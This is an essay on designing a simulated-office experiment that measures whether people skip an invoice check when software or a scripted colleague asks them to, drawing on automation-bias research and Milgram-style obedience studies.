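# Measuring whether people skip verification when a machine or a colleague asks them to

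## What a request to skip a check is, and what counts as deference

Researchers can measure whether people skip a check that is part of their job when a machine or a colleague asks them to. For example, a clerk in an accounts office may have to compare each invoice with the purchase order before she submits it for payment. She can open the order with one click, and the comparison takes about a minute. Then she gets a message on her screen, "The supplier is waiting. Please submit this one without the comparison," and she submits the invoice without comparing it with the order.

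The comparison is a verification step, a check that the clerk has instructions to make and is able to make before she acts. The message is a skip request, and the requester is whoever appears to have sent it, either an automated system or a person. (Software doesn't want anything, of course. It "asks" in the sense that a request appears under its name.)

The University of Texas at El Paso uses a fuller version of this check, described in its *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The order, the record of what arrived and the vendor's invoice must all agree. If they don't, the invoice goes into an exceptions folder and payment stops until someone resolves the difference. Such checks guard against business email compromise, among other things. *From Insight to Action*, by FedPayments Improvement, describes this fraud as criminals emailing what seems to be a legitimate payment request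 from a known sender, often a vendor or a senior executive. A request to skip the check may therefore be an honest shortcut or an attack, and the clerk often can't tell which from the message alone.

### Submitting unchecked work and approving a sign-in

The clerk asks her to hand in work without checking it. Other requests concern authentication, which means confirming an identity or approving access. Suppose her phone shows a prompt to approve a sign-in, and a colleague writes to say that he started it and asks her to press yes. Her verification step is then to find out who started the sign-in, perhaps by calling him.

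CISA's *Implementing Number Matching*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, describes "push bombing", in which an attacker sends one sign-in prompt after another until the user approves by accident or out of annoyance. For organisations that can't yet adopt stronger protection, CISA recommends number matching, which makes part of the check a required step in approving because the user has to type a number from the sign-in screen into the phone.

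An experimenter can't treat the invoice and the sign-in as interchangeable. The clerk can check the invoice on her screen, but to check the sign-in she has to remember whether she just logged in or phone someone, which takes more effort. The office may still be able to stop a wrong payment the next morning, whereas approving a sign-in gives access at once. A request to submit unchecked work names the check to be skipped, while a sign-in prompt usually doesn't mention one. The prompt alone isn't a skip request, because the clerk is free to look into it first, but the colleague's "just press yes" is one. A user who gives in to the fortieth prompt is probably just worn down, so that approval is a poor example of deference.

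### One skipped check, several causes

Suppose a log shows only that the clerk submitted the invoice without opening the order. Quite different things could lie behind that line.

The clerk may have complied with the request. In *Social Influence*, a review of the psychology of compliance and conformity, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) define compliance as acquiescence to a request by a person who recognises that she is being urged to respond in a particular way. Compliance is an act, so a researcher can observe it. The clerk can comply even while she thinks the invoice looks odd.

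She may have deferred, which means that she accepted the sender's word that the invoice was fine instead of checking it herself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical study of how people use decision aids, defines epistemic deference as treating another agent's judgment as more authoritative or credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. Researchers can't observe deference directly, so they have to infer it by comparing conditions, for instance by changing only who sends the message.

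A clerk may also skip a check when no one has asked her to. Reliance is the use of a machine's output, whether or not anyone asked for it to go unchecked. For example, the office software puts a green "matched" label on an invoice, and the clerk submits it because of the label. (In research on alarms, by contrast, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means holding off while it stays silent.) Conformity, as Cialdini and Goldstein define it, is changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others. The clerk conforms if, on the last day of the month, she sees everyone else submit invoices without checking them and does the same.

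People also skip checks because they are in a hurry. A clerk with ten invoices left and a bus leaving in five minutes might skip the comparison with or without a message asking her to. If she receives the message, the log counts her skipping as compliance. A study therefore needs a baseline condition with the same task and verification step but no skip request. Only skipping above that baseline is evidence of the request's effect.

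One way to keep the causes apart is to ask what change would bring the check back.

| Why the clerk skips the comparison | What should bring it back |
| --- | --- |
| Haste | More time, whether or not a message arrives |
| Reliance | Removing the "matched" label |
| Conformity | Colleagues who visibly make the comparison |
| Compliance without deference | Withdrawing the request, or making it easy to refuse |
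| Deference | A reason to doubt that the sender knows |

Actual people will mix these. A hurried clerk is probably readier to take someone's word.

Deference isn't always a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that it can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they can't verify, or can't verify in reasonable time. That doesn't apply to the clerk, whose check takes a minute. But if the sender is the buyer who placed the order and has just read both documents, the clerk can reasonably take her word. A study therefore has to record separately whether the clerk deferred and whether the invoice was wrong.

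### The vocabulary of unchecked machines

In research on cockpits and control rooms, automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's cues in place of one's own search for information. The psychologist Linda Skitka describes two errors it can lead to (Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA). In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it. For example, software that normally flags duplicate invoices misses one, and the clerk misses it too. In a commission error, people follow a wrong directive or warning, either without verifying it or despite other information that contradicts it. For example, an order lists 50 chairs, but the software recommends payment for 500 and the clerk pays for 500.

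Complacency means checking an automated system less than the task requires. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats it as overlapping with automation bias, with attention central to both. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* distinguishes three routes to a commission error. A person may check only some of the information, look at all of it without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. Complacency in the usual sense covers only the first route, so a person can make a commission error without being complacent.

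Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where people follow a cue without consulting accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, where they have attended to that evidence and follow the cue anyway. They reserve epistemic deference for the strong form and regard the weak form as closer to negligence. This distinction doesn't fit the clerk's case neatly. She is asked not to look, so if she complies she will rarely have seen any contrary evidence, yet she may have skipped the comparison because she thought the sender's word was good enough. Calling this negligence leaves out the sender's role. For skip requests, deference has to include taking someone's word instead of checking, as well as trusting it over contrary evidence from a check.

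They also exclude from automation bias any errors that come from an unreasonable workload, and cases where the contrary evidence was available but too hard to reach. These exclusions are easy to forget when designing a task. A clerk with four hundred invoices and one hour isn't showing a bias when she stops comparing. The words "able to make" in the definition of a verification step exclude the same cases.

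None of these terms requires a request to skip a check. A machine shows a label, a warning or a diagnosis, and the person decides how far to look into it. A clerk can double-check a green label without offending anyone. Answering a request with "no, I'll compare it first" may be harder, because the clerk has to turn down a person or a machine.

### A simulated office and a scripted colleague

To see how people respond to such a request, researchers can build a human-in-the-loop simulation, a simulated task in which a real person's decisions affect what happens next, as in a flight simulator. ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, from a computing society's simulation group, presents the method mainly as a form of training and adds that it is a cost-effective way to evaluate human performance and behaviour. In the clerk's version, she makes her own decisions about invented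 invoices from an invented supplier in an invented office. The next invoice appears when she submits, and the researchers write likely replies in advance in case she writes back to ask why.

Writers on AI also use "human in the loop" for a person who has to approve what a system does. The participant in a simulation about approving a machine's work is in the loop in both senses, since they take part in the simulation and decide whether to approve the work.

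When the requester is a colleague, a confederate can play the part. A confederate works for the researchers and follows a script, but the participant takes them for another participant or a fellow employee. A sample debriefing from the science-video publisher JoVE explains that this deception makes the situation feel real and ensures that every participant meets similar behaviour. For a mock-jury study, *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, two trained confederates received a script and a checklist of anticipated arguments, with guidance on how to respond depending on the other jurors' opinions. When the requester is automated, the researchers don't need an actor and can use messages timed to appear when the study calls for them.

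### Why it might matter who asks

Some compliance has little to do with the requester. According to a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Requests*, people tend to comply automatically with a small, polite request, especially when something else occupies their attention. In a busy office, a request to skip a check is small, usually polite, and arrives while the clerk is doing something else. Researchers should therefore expect some people to say yes to almost anyone, and count only compliance beyond that baseline as deference to a particular requester.

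The most obvious reason to go along with a request is presumed accuracy. The clerk may think the sender is right, since software may already have read both documents, and the buyer in purchasing placed the order. This reason fits the definition of deference best. Jovchevski and colleagues trace excessive trust in machines partly to the machines' reputation and partly to good past experience with them, and either could lead a clerk to trust a system more readily than a colleague. A clerk who has seen the software make mistakes might do the opposite.

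A manager's request, by contrast, carries weight because managers have the right to give orders. Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish authority based on expertise from authority based on position in a hierarchy, and they use the distinction to separate mere compliance from obedience. One person often has both kinds of authority, as some scholars say the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies did. But a manager who knows nothing about the invoice can still order the clerk to skip the comparison, and she can obey without believing him. Software's rank is less clear, because it formally has none, but the firm installed it and told the staff to work through it, so an instruction on its screen may look like an instruction from the firm.

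Social closeness should make the clerk more likely to comply with a colleague than with software. Friendship or liking is one of the six principles Cialdini drew from observing the techniques of marketers, fund-raisers and salespeople. The Macmillan textbook adds that people often find it hard to look a requester in the eye and say no. A chat window removes the eye contact, but the clerk may still have to sit next to her colleague the next day, a reason for courtesy that doesn't apply to software. Her self-image also matters, since Cialdini and Goldstein count a favourable view of oneself among the main motives for compliance. It could make her more or less likely to comply, depending on whether she prides herself on being helpful or careful.

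Skipping the check can also protect the clerk from blame, because the clerk can point to the message if the payment goes wrong. Skitka's questionnaire included items on whether the automated aid had allowed participants to "off-load responsibility" for parts of the task. Going against a system can be riskier than following it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs. Physicians who want to prescribe outside its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers, which puts their reputation and even their licence at stake. Jovchevski and colleagues describe this as a form of deference that institutions produce, but it seems closer to compliance, because the physician may not believe the score.

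These reasons aren't enough to predict whether people will defer more to a machine or a colleague. Presumed accuracy may favour the machine, while rank and closeness probably favour the person. Blame could favour either, since a manager can accept responsibility and a program can't, but people also commonly defend themselves by saying "the system told me to". A study that changes the sender's name from "Invoice Assistant" to "Maria, Purchasing" changes all of these factors at once, so a difference in compliance would show that the sender matters but not why.

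### People who approve the work of AI tools

People who approve what AI tools produce are in much the same position as the clerk. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, may finish a piece of code and report that all the tests pass, or stop midway to ask for permission to run a command or sign in to an account. Someone then has to check the work or request, or approve it without checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. If approvers mostly accept the tool's claims without checking, their approval adds little protection, even though the decision is still recorded under a person's name.

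Several kinds of study provide evidence on how often people skip a check when asked. In laboratory studies, participants receive a machine's advice and a way to check it. Other experiments attribute instructions to a machine or to a person. Field trials and workplace simulations send people scripted requests. Researchers have also asked people what they would do, which is useful mainly when the answers can be compared with what people did. In some trials, participants supervise AI agents directly. These studies can record reliance or compliance, but any conclusion about deference depends on how well their conditions separate the effect of the sender's word from everything else that leads people to skip a check.

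## Building the simulation: the task, the requester's script and the planned replies

Researchers could simulate the clerk's office with ordinary web software. The version described here is an invented example, and its numbers only illustrate the choices.

### The invoice task

The participant sits alone at a screen and processes 24 invoices for a made-up company. For each one she can open the purchase order, compare the quantity, price and supplier's bank account, then press "Submit" or "Flag". The instructions contain a standing rule: "Compare every invoice with its purchase order before you submit it." To show that she knows the rule and can follow it, she first practises on three invoices, one of which doesn't match its order, and she can start the real work only after she has flagged that one.

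Checking has to take up the participant's own time, or she'd have no reason to skip it. She gets a flat fee and can go home once she finishes the last invoice, so each comparison she skips saves her about a minute. The researchers allow an hour for work that takes 35 minutes with every comparison made, so that she doesn't skip any just because she's running out of time.

Checking also has to turn up errors sometimes. If thirteen comparisons in a row found nothing, she might reasonably decide that checking was pointless and stop, whether or not she got a message. Invoices 4, 9 and 20 therefore contain planted errors, such as a bank account number with two digits swapped, that she can see only by opening the order.

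The skip request arrives as invoice 14 opens. For a random half of the participants, invoice 14 contains an error that they can see only by opening the order. The error therefore can't influence whether they open the order, but it shows whether those who do will submit the invoice even though the order contradicts it.

A version about sign-ins needs its own task and more care with credentials. The participant gets a made-up user name and password that work only inside the simulation. The approval prompt appears on a drawing of a phone on her screen, never on her own phone, and her verification step is to open a list of recent sign-in attempts. Some people will type a real password out of habit, so the program should record only whether the entry matched the made-up password, never the entry itself.

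### Who appears to send the request

The program assigns each participant at random to one of four groups, which differ only in what they see at invoice 14.

| Group | Text on the screen | Name above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | "The supplier is waiting." | None |
| Unsigned notice | "The supplier is waiting. Please submit this one without the comparison." | None |
| System | The same two sentences | Invoice Assistant |
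| Colleague | The same two sentences | Maria, Purchasing |

Each row of the table adds one thing to the row above. The baseline group gets the interruption and the time pressure but no request to skip verification. The unsigned notice adds permission to skip, but no particular person to trust or disappoint. If people skip as often after the notice as after a message from Maria, permission was all they needed, and the study has found no sign that they defer to her.

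Some people may still take the notice for the firm's own instruction, so at the end the researchers should ask everyone in that group who they thought wrote it. If most answer "the system", the study in effect has two system groups and can no longer test permission.

Even a clear gap between Maria and the notice could come from courtesy. A larger study could better separate deference from courtesy by varying what the sender can know. Among participants with a named sender, half would read in the instructions that the sender can see the purchase orders, and half that the sender can't. Courtesy should affect both groups about equally. If people skip verification less often when the sender can't see the orders, the difference is a fair estimate of how much they were taking the sender's word.

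The message has to be worded the same whether it comes from Maria or the software. It can't contain "I", which sounds odd from software, or "I've already looked at it", which adds a new reason to comply. Replies come after eight seconds under either name, because a colleague who answers instantly seems like a machine. These choices make the simulation less realistic, since a real colleague would be chattier and real software would be quicker. The study therefore compares two names on the same message, not a typical colleague with a typical program.

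Each participant should see only one of the four versions, because answering one request may affect how they answer the next. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021), participants were ordered to give another person mildly painful electric shocks. Some also had a block of trials in which they could freely decide whether to shock. With the stated purpose and payment held the same, these participants disobeyed orders less than those without the free block, and some said it had given them enough freedom to go along with the orders. A clerk who has just refused the Invoice Assistant might likewise feel obliged to say yes to Maria.

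### Milgram's prods as a script

The participant may reply to the message on the screen, so the researchers need to decide beforehand what happens next. The best-known script of this kind comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told participants that they were helping with a study of memory. Each participant was the "teacher" and had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The shocks were fake and the learner was a confederate.

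Milgram's script gave the experimenter the same four replies, called prods, to use in a fixed order with every teacher who balked. *‘The last possible resort’* (Gibson, 2013) reprints them from Milgram's first paper. The experimenter was to begin with "Please continue", then say that continuing was required, then that it was essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." At each new sign of reluctance, he was to start again from the first prod. He also had two special prods, one for worries about injury and one for worries about the learner's wishes.

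On the tapes that Gibson listened to, the experimenter sometimes departed from the published procedure. In one session a participant refused to go on unless the experimenter asked the learner first. The experimenter, John Williams, apparently left the room for less than a minute, came back and said that the learner seemed willing. Later that evening he and Milgram agreed to keep this move as a last resort, for participants who explicitly asked for it. Williams used it twice more, both times before he had gone through all four prods and without a clear request. The following April, when a woman asked for the same thing, he told her that he couldn't have any contact with the learner except through the microphone. Milgram's published accounts don't mention the move.

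All three participants who got this treatment broke off later anyway, so it didn't raise the number who went to the end. It's still a warning, because similar requests got opposite answers in different months and readers had no way of knowing. This wasn't the only departure. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) notes that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods.

It is also unclear whether the requester should push at all. *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text by Uzelac and Yang, describes work by Burger, Girgis and Manning in which participants became less likely to comply as the prods grew more forceful. It also describes an experiment by Haslam, Reicher and Birney in which prods that appealed to the goals of science predicted that people would continue, while prods perceived as orders did not. So escalation changes the kind of pressure participants face, because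 the requester comes across as bossier by the fourth message than in the first.

Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, shortened the script for ethical reasons. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used only the first prod. If he was still reluctant, she asked whether he wanted to quit, and ended the session if he said yes. Six of the 40 participants left this way.

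### The response branches

The clerk's requester asks once and never insists. Each row of the table lists a reaction the researchers foresee, called a response branch, and the reply that follows it. The replies are the same whichever name the requester has.

| What the participant does | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| Complies at once | "Thank you." The next invoice opens. |
| Hesitates, then complies | Nothing while she waits, then "Thank you." |
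| Asks why | "The supplier is waiting for this one." If she asks again: "There's nothing to add on this one." |
| Checks anyway | No reply. "Submit" and "Flag" work as usual. |
| Refuses in writing | "All right, thank you." The request doesn't come back. |
| Reports the request with the "Report a problem" button | "Your report has arrived. Please carry on with the invoices." |
| Quits | The program stops, and a researcher comes in, pays her the full fee and explains the study. |
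| Does something unforeseen | "Noted, thank you." A researcher reads what she wrote and decides whether to step in. |

The replies are deliberately dull. Most of the risk is in the third row, where a helpful writer would be tempted to let Maria explain herself, which would give the participant a new argument. The silence in the second row matters too, because a nudge after twenty seconds would be a second request to skip, and only slow participants would get it.

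A participant can pass through several rows. She may ask why, get her answer, open the order after all and then submit. The two groups without a named sender have nobody to write to, so "asks why" can't happen there. Comparisons between the groups have to account for the fact that a named sender also gives participants a chance to talk.

Some messages will be about the study itself, for example "Is Maria a real person?" A researcher, rather than either requester, should reply outside the fiction that questions about the study come at the end and that the participant can stop now if she prefers.

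Benishek, Lazzara and colleagues (2015), in *The Template of Events for Applied and Critical Healthcare Simulation (TEACH Sim)*, recommend contingency plans of this kind for medical training, so that the scenario still makes sense whatever the learner does. They point out that a flowchart clearly shows how one event depends on an earlier answer, while a table can hide it. The clerk's script is short enough for a table, but a table would no longer be enough if a second request later in the session depended on her first answer.

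### What pilots are for

Researchers can't foresee every reply the script will need, so they run two pilots. In the first, perhaps ten people think aloud as they do the task, while a researcher answers their messages freely and keeps a list of their reactions. Any reaction that turns up three times gets its own row. If several people ask "Who is this?", for instance, the introduction of the two senders was too brief. The second pilot tests the fixed script on twenty new people. The researchers then freeze the script and leave the pilot data out of the results. Pilot testing is easy to neglect, and only two of the six scenario templates that Benishek and colleagues compare have a place to record it.

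Researchers can also use pilots to get the result they want. Nestar Russell, who went through Milgram's papers for *Milgram's Obedience to Authority experiments*, describes how Milgram kept adding manipulative techniques and easing participants' tension over several pilot studies. According to The Psychologist, this trial and error is how Milgram ensured a high rate of obedience in his first official experiment.

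Caspar adjusted her experiment in the opposite direction. Only 27 of about 800 people in her earlier experiments had disobeyed, too few to study, so she sensibly built six versions to find one that produced more disobedience. The clerk's study could have the same problem. If nineteen out of twenty pilot participants skip the comparison whichever name they see, the study can't detect a difference between names, and the researchers may have to make the check quicker or the hurry milder. After such tuning, the overall share who skip is weak evidence about real offices, but the study can still estimate the gap between the groups.

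### Deciding beforehand what counts as a response

Training researchers Fowlkes and colleagues (1994) developed a method for scoring scripted situations called TARGETs, short for "targeted acceptable responses to generated events or tasks". Trainers plant events in an exercise, list the acceptable responses to each event in advance, and then record whether each response occurred.

Rosen, Salas and colleagues (2008), in *Promoting Teamwork*, show how this works for young doctors in emergency medicine. In their example, a patient has collapsed, and a confederate playing a technician gives far too shallow chest compressions at 40 a minute. The listed response is for the doctor to show the technician how to do it properly. An observer marks only whether she did, with a separate column for when an instructor had to coach her. Rosen and colleagues argue that this makes ratings more reliable, because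 observers know when to look and don't have to judge how well someone did. *A Team Training Field Research Study*, a later study that used TARGETs checklists with soldiers, cites 89 per cent agreement between observers for the method.

They also write the script last, after setting out, in order, the skills to train, the specific objectives, the setting, the events, the acceptable responses and the checklist. Benishek and colleagues similarly warn against starting from an interesting case. For the clerk's study, it's safer to first choose the act to measure, which is opening the order before submitting invoice 14, and then write the message that gives people a reason not to do it. Starting with a clever fraud would mean working out only afterwards what it measures.

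The checklist for invoice 14 could have just four items: whether the participant opened the order before submitting, asked a question, refused, or reported the request. Rosen's coaching column could also be used here to mark participants who opened the order only after the requester had answered them. The program can score clicks automatically, but two people should read the written messages independently, since "Are you sure?" could be a question or a polite refusal.

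The method doesn't carry over completely, because doctors largely agree on how to do chest compressions, whereas a reasonable employee might think the purchasing department is entitled to waive a check. The checklist should therefore record only what people did, not whether it was wise.

### A live confederate, a hidden operator or a program

Medical simulations use live confederates because they can respond to anything a participant says. But a confederate may drift from the script, as Gibson found Milgram's experimenter doing on the tapes. Gibson quotes the psychologist John Darley, who thought the experimenter had come to see his job as doing whatever was necessary to keep the teacher going. A confederate also knows whether she is playing Maria or the Invoice Assistant, and may be warmer as Maria.

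In what software designers call a Wizard of Oz study, the participant believes that she is dealing with a machine while a hidden person picks the replies. This suits the clerk's case well if the operator can only choose from the table of branches and can't type. The operator's screen can also leave out the sender's name so that he doesn't know whether he is playing Maria or the system, although a participant will occasionally reveal it by writing "Hi Maria".

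A fully automated script gives every participant the same thing at exactly the same moment. Caspar needed that precision for brain recordings, so she used prerecorded orders. To make them sound live, she recorded each sentence six times with small variations and added the background noise of an intercom. A program is weakest at handling unexpected messages, the last row of the table. A language model could improvise replies, but then participants would no longer get the same script. It would be better to have the model choose a branch and keep the wording fixed.

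For the clerk's study, the automated script with an operator on call for unforeseen replies seems the best of these options. Its drawback is that it deceives participants about Maria, who is really a program, but not about the Invoice Assistant, and participants may sense the deception. Having a research assistant called Maria send the scripted lines from another room would reduce this difference between the two requesters.

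### Whether participants obey the requester or the experimenter

The main objection to such a study is that the participant is answering the researchers rather than Maria. The participant knows that researchers built the office, so she may read any message in it as what they want her to do. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants guess what the researchers want.

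There is good evidence that people in experiments think this way. Caspar asked participants who hadn't deliberately disobeyed her why they hadn't, and sorted the reasons given by 70 of them. Thirty-one mentioned the science, for example not wanting to bias the study, and 31 mentioned respect for authority. She had also told some participants that the button presses served a particular scientific purpose. They refused about 20 per cent of the orders to shock, compared with 43 per cent among participants who were given no purpose.

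In Caspar's and Milgram's experiments, the experimenter, or someone who appeared to be the experimenter, gave the orders. In the clerk's study, the experimenter tells the clerk to check, and someone else asks her not to. A participant who wants to please the experimenter therefore has at least as much reason to open the order as to leave it closed. Because the experimenter is the same for all four groups, a general wish to please can't by itself produce a difference between the groups.

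Participants' guesses about the study's purpose could bias the comparison if those guesses depend on the requester's name. A participant who sees "Invoice Assistant" may think the study is about people trusting AI too much, and open the order so as not to look gullible. The same participant wouldn't get that idea from seeing "Maria, Purchasing". Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, so the researchers have to ask participants what they were thinking.

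Researchers can start with comprehension checks. Before the task, the participant has to say what she must do before submitting an invoice. Afterwards, she says who sent the message at invoice 14 and whether she could have opened the order. If she gets the last question wrong, she may have thought the request meant that the software no longer let her open the order.

The participant then answers suspicion probes, ordered from vague to specific, before anyone explains the study. They cover what she thought the study was about, whether anything seemed odd, whether she thought the message was part of the study and, if so, whether that changed what she did. If the system group guesses the purpose far more often than the colleague group, a difference in their behaviour is hard to interpret.

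The answers need careful reading, though. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations recorded right after Milgram's sessions, in which most obedient participants justified continuing by saying they hadn't believed the learner was really being harmed. That may be true, but a person who has just given the maximum shock would also like to believe it about herself. A clerk who has just submitted a false invoice has a similar but weaker motive to say she knew it was a test.

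*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, by Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, offers some support for taking the doubts seriously. Using an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, they found that in 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed that the shocks hurt gave lower shocks on average than those who didn't. If the same holds for invoices, disbelief makes people skip verification more often, and a simulation that participants don't believe will overstate compliance.

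The researchers also need to decide in advance how to handle participants who become suspicious of the setup. The safest approach is to include everyone in the main result and report the result without the suspicious participants alongside it. Without a rule set in advance, it's easy to exclude people because of how they behaved in the task.

### Real consequences and virtual victims

Caspar used real shocks so that participants wouldn't have to wonder whether the person receiving them was acting. Participants came in pairs and took turns giving and receiving shocks, at a level each person had accepted beforehand. The person giving the shocks could see the other's hand twitch on a video screen.

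Caspar used no cover story for the shocks, but she invented the scientific purpose that half of the groups heard and attached electrodes to their fingers to make it convincing. Her description of the design as having no cover story is therefore only partly true. The design answers doubts about whether the harm is real, but it doesn't deal with the experimenter's authority, as the 31 people who obeyed for the sake of science show, so it remains unclear whom people are obeying.

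The researchers running the clerk's study could borrow the useful part by promising ten dollars to a charity for each participant, taking off two dollars for every wrong invoice she submits, and actually paying out what remains. She would then know that her decision at invoice 14 has a small consequence outside the simulation.

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) took the opposite approach and told participants that the victim wasn't real. The 34 participants gave "shocks" to a computer-generated woman. Twenty-three saw and heard her throughout as she complained, protested and finally slumped forward. The other eleven saw her only briefly at the start and then got her answers as text, without protests.

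People who could see her behaved in some ways as if she were a person. When she stopped answering near the end, they waited a median of 23 seconds before announcing the next shock, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them repeated the question to her. Twelve of the 23 had wanted to stop at some point, and six did stop early. In the text group, one person had wanted to stop and nobody did. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues later found that participants read the correct answer to a virtual learner with more emphasis, as if to help him. To check whether this was only because the correct word was printed in capitals, they had another group read the same words with no learner present. That group emphasised it less.

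So knowing that a situation is artificial doesn't make people's behaviour in it meaningless. For the clerk, however, the support is weaker than it looks, because she gets text on a screen and the text group hardly reacted. That group saw no face and received no protests, and either could explain the weak reaction. Slater and colleagues say they don't know what effect written protests would have had.

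They excluded one participant who had decided in advance to leave early because she knew Milgram's work, which is defensible. Excluding another who had stopped after only five shocks is more questionable, because stopping was one of the things they were studying and one person in a group of 23 can noticeably affect the results.

A study of deference aims to find out why people comply, so it can't disregard their reasons as Slater and colleagues do. They argue that it doesn't really matter whether people continued out of obedience, politeness or respect for expertise, since they continued. That's reasonable if the aim is to show that a virtual scene can get people to comply.

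### Consent, deception and debriefing

Every statement in the consent form for the clerk's study can be true. The form tells her that the company and its payments are invented, that the program records what she does, that she can leave at any time with her full fee, and that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. It doesn't tell her that one message matters more than the rest or that Maria's lines are scripted. An ethics committee has to decide whether the research question justifies leaving this out.

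The right to leave needs careful wording. When participants asked what to do, Slater's experimenter told them that they could stop whenever they wanted but that it was best for the experiment to continue. Caspar gave a similar answer to people who asked whether they really had to follow orders. Both replies let participants stop but also show which choice the experimenter prefers, which would spoil the clerk's study. Her researcher should say that she can stop without losing her fee, and that he can't advise her on the invoices.

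Recent studies in Milgram's tradition take extensive precautions when the stress is high. Jerry Burger's partial replication, as Uzelac and Yang describe it, stopped at the learner's first spoken protest, screened participants in two steps and had a clinical psychologist run the sessions, ready to end them at any sign of excessive stress. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* used ten shocks instead of thirty, left out the learner's last demand to be released, and told participants at least three times that they could withdraw and keep their money. Working on an invoice is much less upsetting than hearing someone scream, so the clerk's study hardly needs a clinical psychologist, but it does need someone in the building who can talk to embarrassed participants.

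Sometimes asking for consent beforehand would ruin the observation. For *Pointing to Visible and Invisible Targets*, researchers used scripted words to ask strangers the way to the library and secretly recorded their answers. They then explained what they had done, asked for consent, and deleted the recording of anyone who didn't give it. The clerk has already agreed to be in a study, but she should get the same choice about her data once she knows what the study was about.

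Debriefing starts after the suspicion probes, because participants can't reliably report what they suspected once they know the truth. The researcher then explains that the request was scripted, why the study needed it, and that no supplier was paid. The researcher should also tell participants who submitted a false invoice that the message was written to make skipping verification easy, and reassure those who checked that they weren't rude to Maria.

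Deception also makes later studies harder to run. Several of Caspar's volunteers arrived convinced that she was hiding something, and believed her only when they were allowed to choose their roles or felt the first shock. She blames the frequent use of cover stories in psychology. Clerks who have dealt with a scripted requester like Maria may doubt the next requester, even if that person is real.

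## Recording and analysing what participants do

At invoice 14, the clerk either opens the purchase order before she submits or she doesn't. That yes or no is the main result. The program should record a good deal more, though, because two clerks with the same answer may have done very different things. Suppose a participant in the colleague group leaves this log:

| Seconds after invoice 14 opens | Event |
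| --- | --- |
| 0 | Maria's message appears |
| 6 | Participant writes "Why?" |
| 14 | Reply: "The supplier is waiting for this one." |
| 21 | Participant opens the purchase order |
| 33 | Participant closes the order |
| 37 | Participant presses "Submit" |

She counts as having checked, but she had the order open for only 12 seconds, and a full comparison takes about a minute. If her invoice contained the planted error, she submitted it with the error still in it. She also asked a question and went through two response branches, "asks why" and "checks anyway".

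For each of the 24 invoices, the program should record which documents the participant opened and for how long, what she submitted or flagged, what she wrote, whether she reported a problem, and which branch she took. Records from the first 13 show how carefully each person works before any message arrives, which helps later with the statistics.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people who get wrong answers from AI systems. Nearly all of the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether people doubted it or tried to check it. Blanchard and colleagues recommend using behavioural traces, such as which sources someone consulted, to observe these steps more directly.

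### Verification time and the share of information opened

Two log-based measures from automation research suit the clerk's study. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used both with engineering students who looked after a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Each stayed visible for ten seconds.

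Verification time is the number of seconds from the alarm to the first repair order, whether or not the order is right. For the clerk, it runs from opening invoice 14 to choosing "Submit" or "Flag". The participant above took 37 seconds, but she spent eight of them waiting for a reply. Two of the four groups have nobody to write to, so the researchers should subtract such waits before comparing groups. Even then the measure is rough, because someone who spends half a minute wondering whether it would be rude to refuse Maria gets the same verification time as someone who spends it checking.

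The other measure is the share of necessary items that a person opened before acting. Manzey and colleagues decided beforehand what each fault required. Simple faults took two readings, harder ones three or four, and the hardest two readings plus two actions on the system itself. They also counted readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. Keeping the two counts separate is useful, since people may drop the optional readings only because they have learned what they can do without.

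The clerk needs three figures from the order: the quantity, the price and the bank account number. One click shows her all three, so the share she views can only be 0 or 1. If the researchers hid each figure until she clicked on it, someone who looked at the quantity and price but not the account number would score two thirds. The extra clicks would slow checking, though, and might lead more people to skip it. The score also gives the three figures equal weight, although a fraudster would care mostly about the account number.

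A log records what was on the screen, but the person may not have taken it all in. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong. In the second, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had looked at and how those readings compared. This let them distinguish participants who had opened everything but couldn't report what they had seen, and so hadn't taken it in, from those who could report the contradiction but had discounted it.

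The clerk's study could freeze the screen after invoice 14 and ask whether the account numbers matched. That question would reveal what the study is about, so anything measured afterwards would be of little use. Manzey and colleagues had the same problem, and told participants to expect five blocks of work so that nobody could tell when the session would end.

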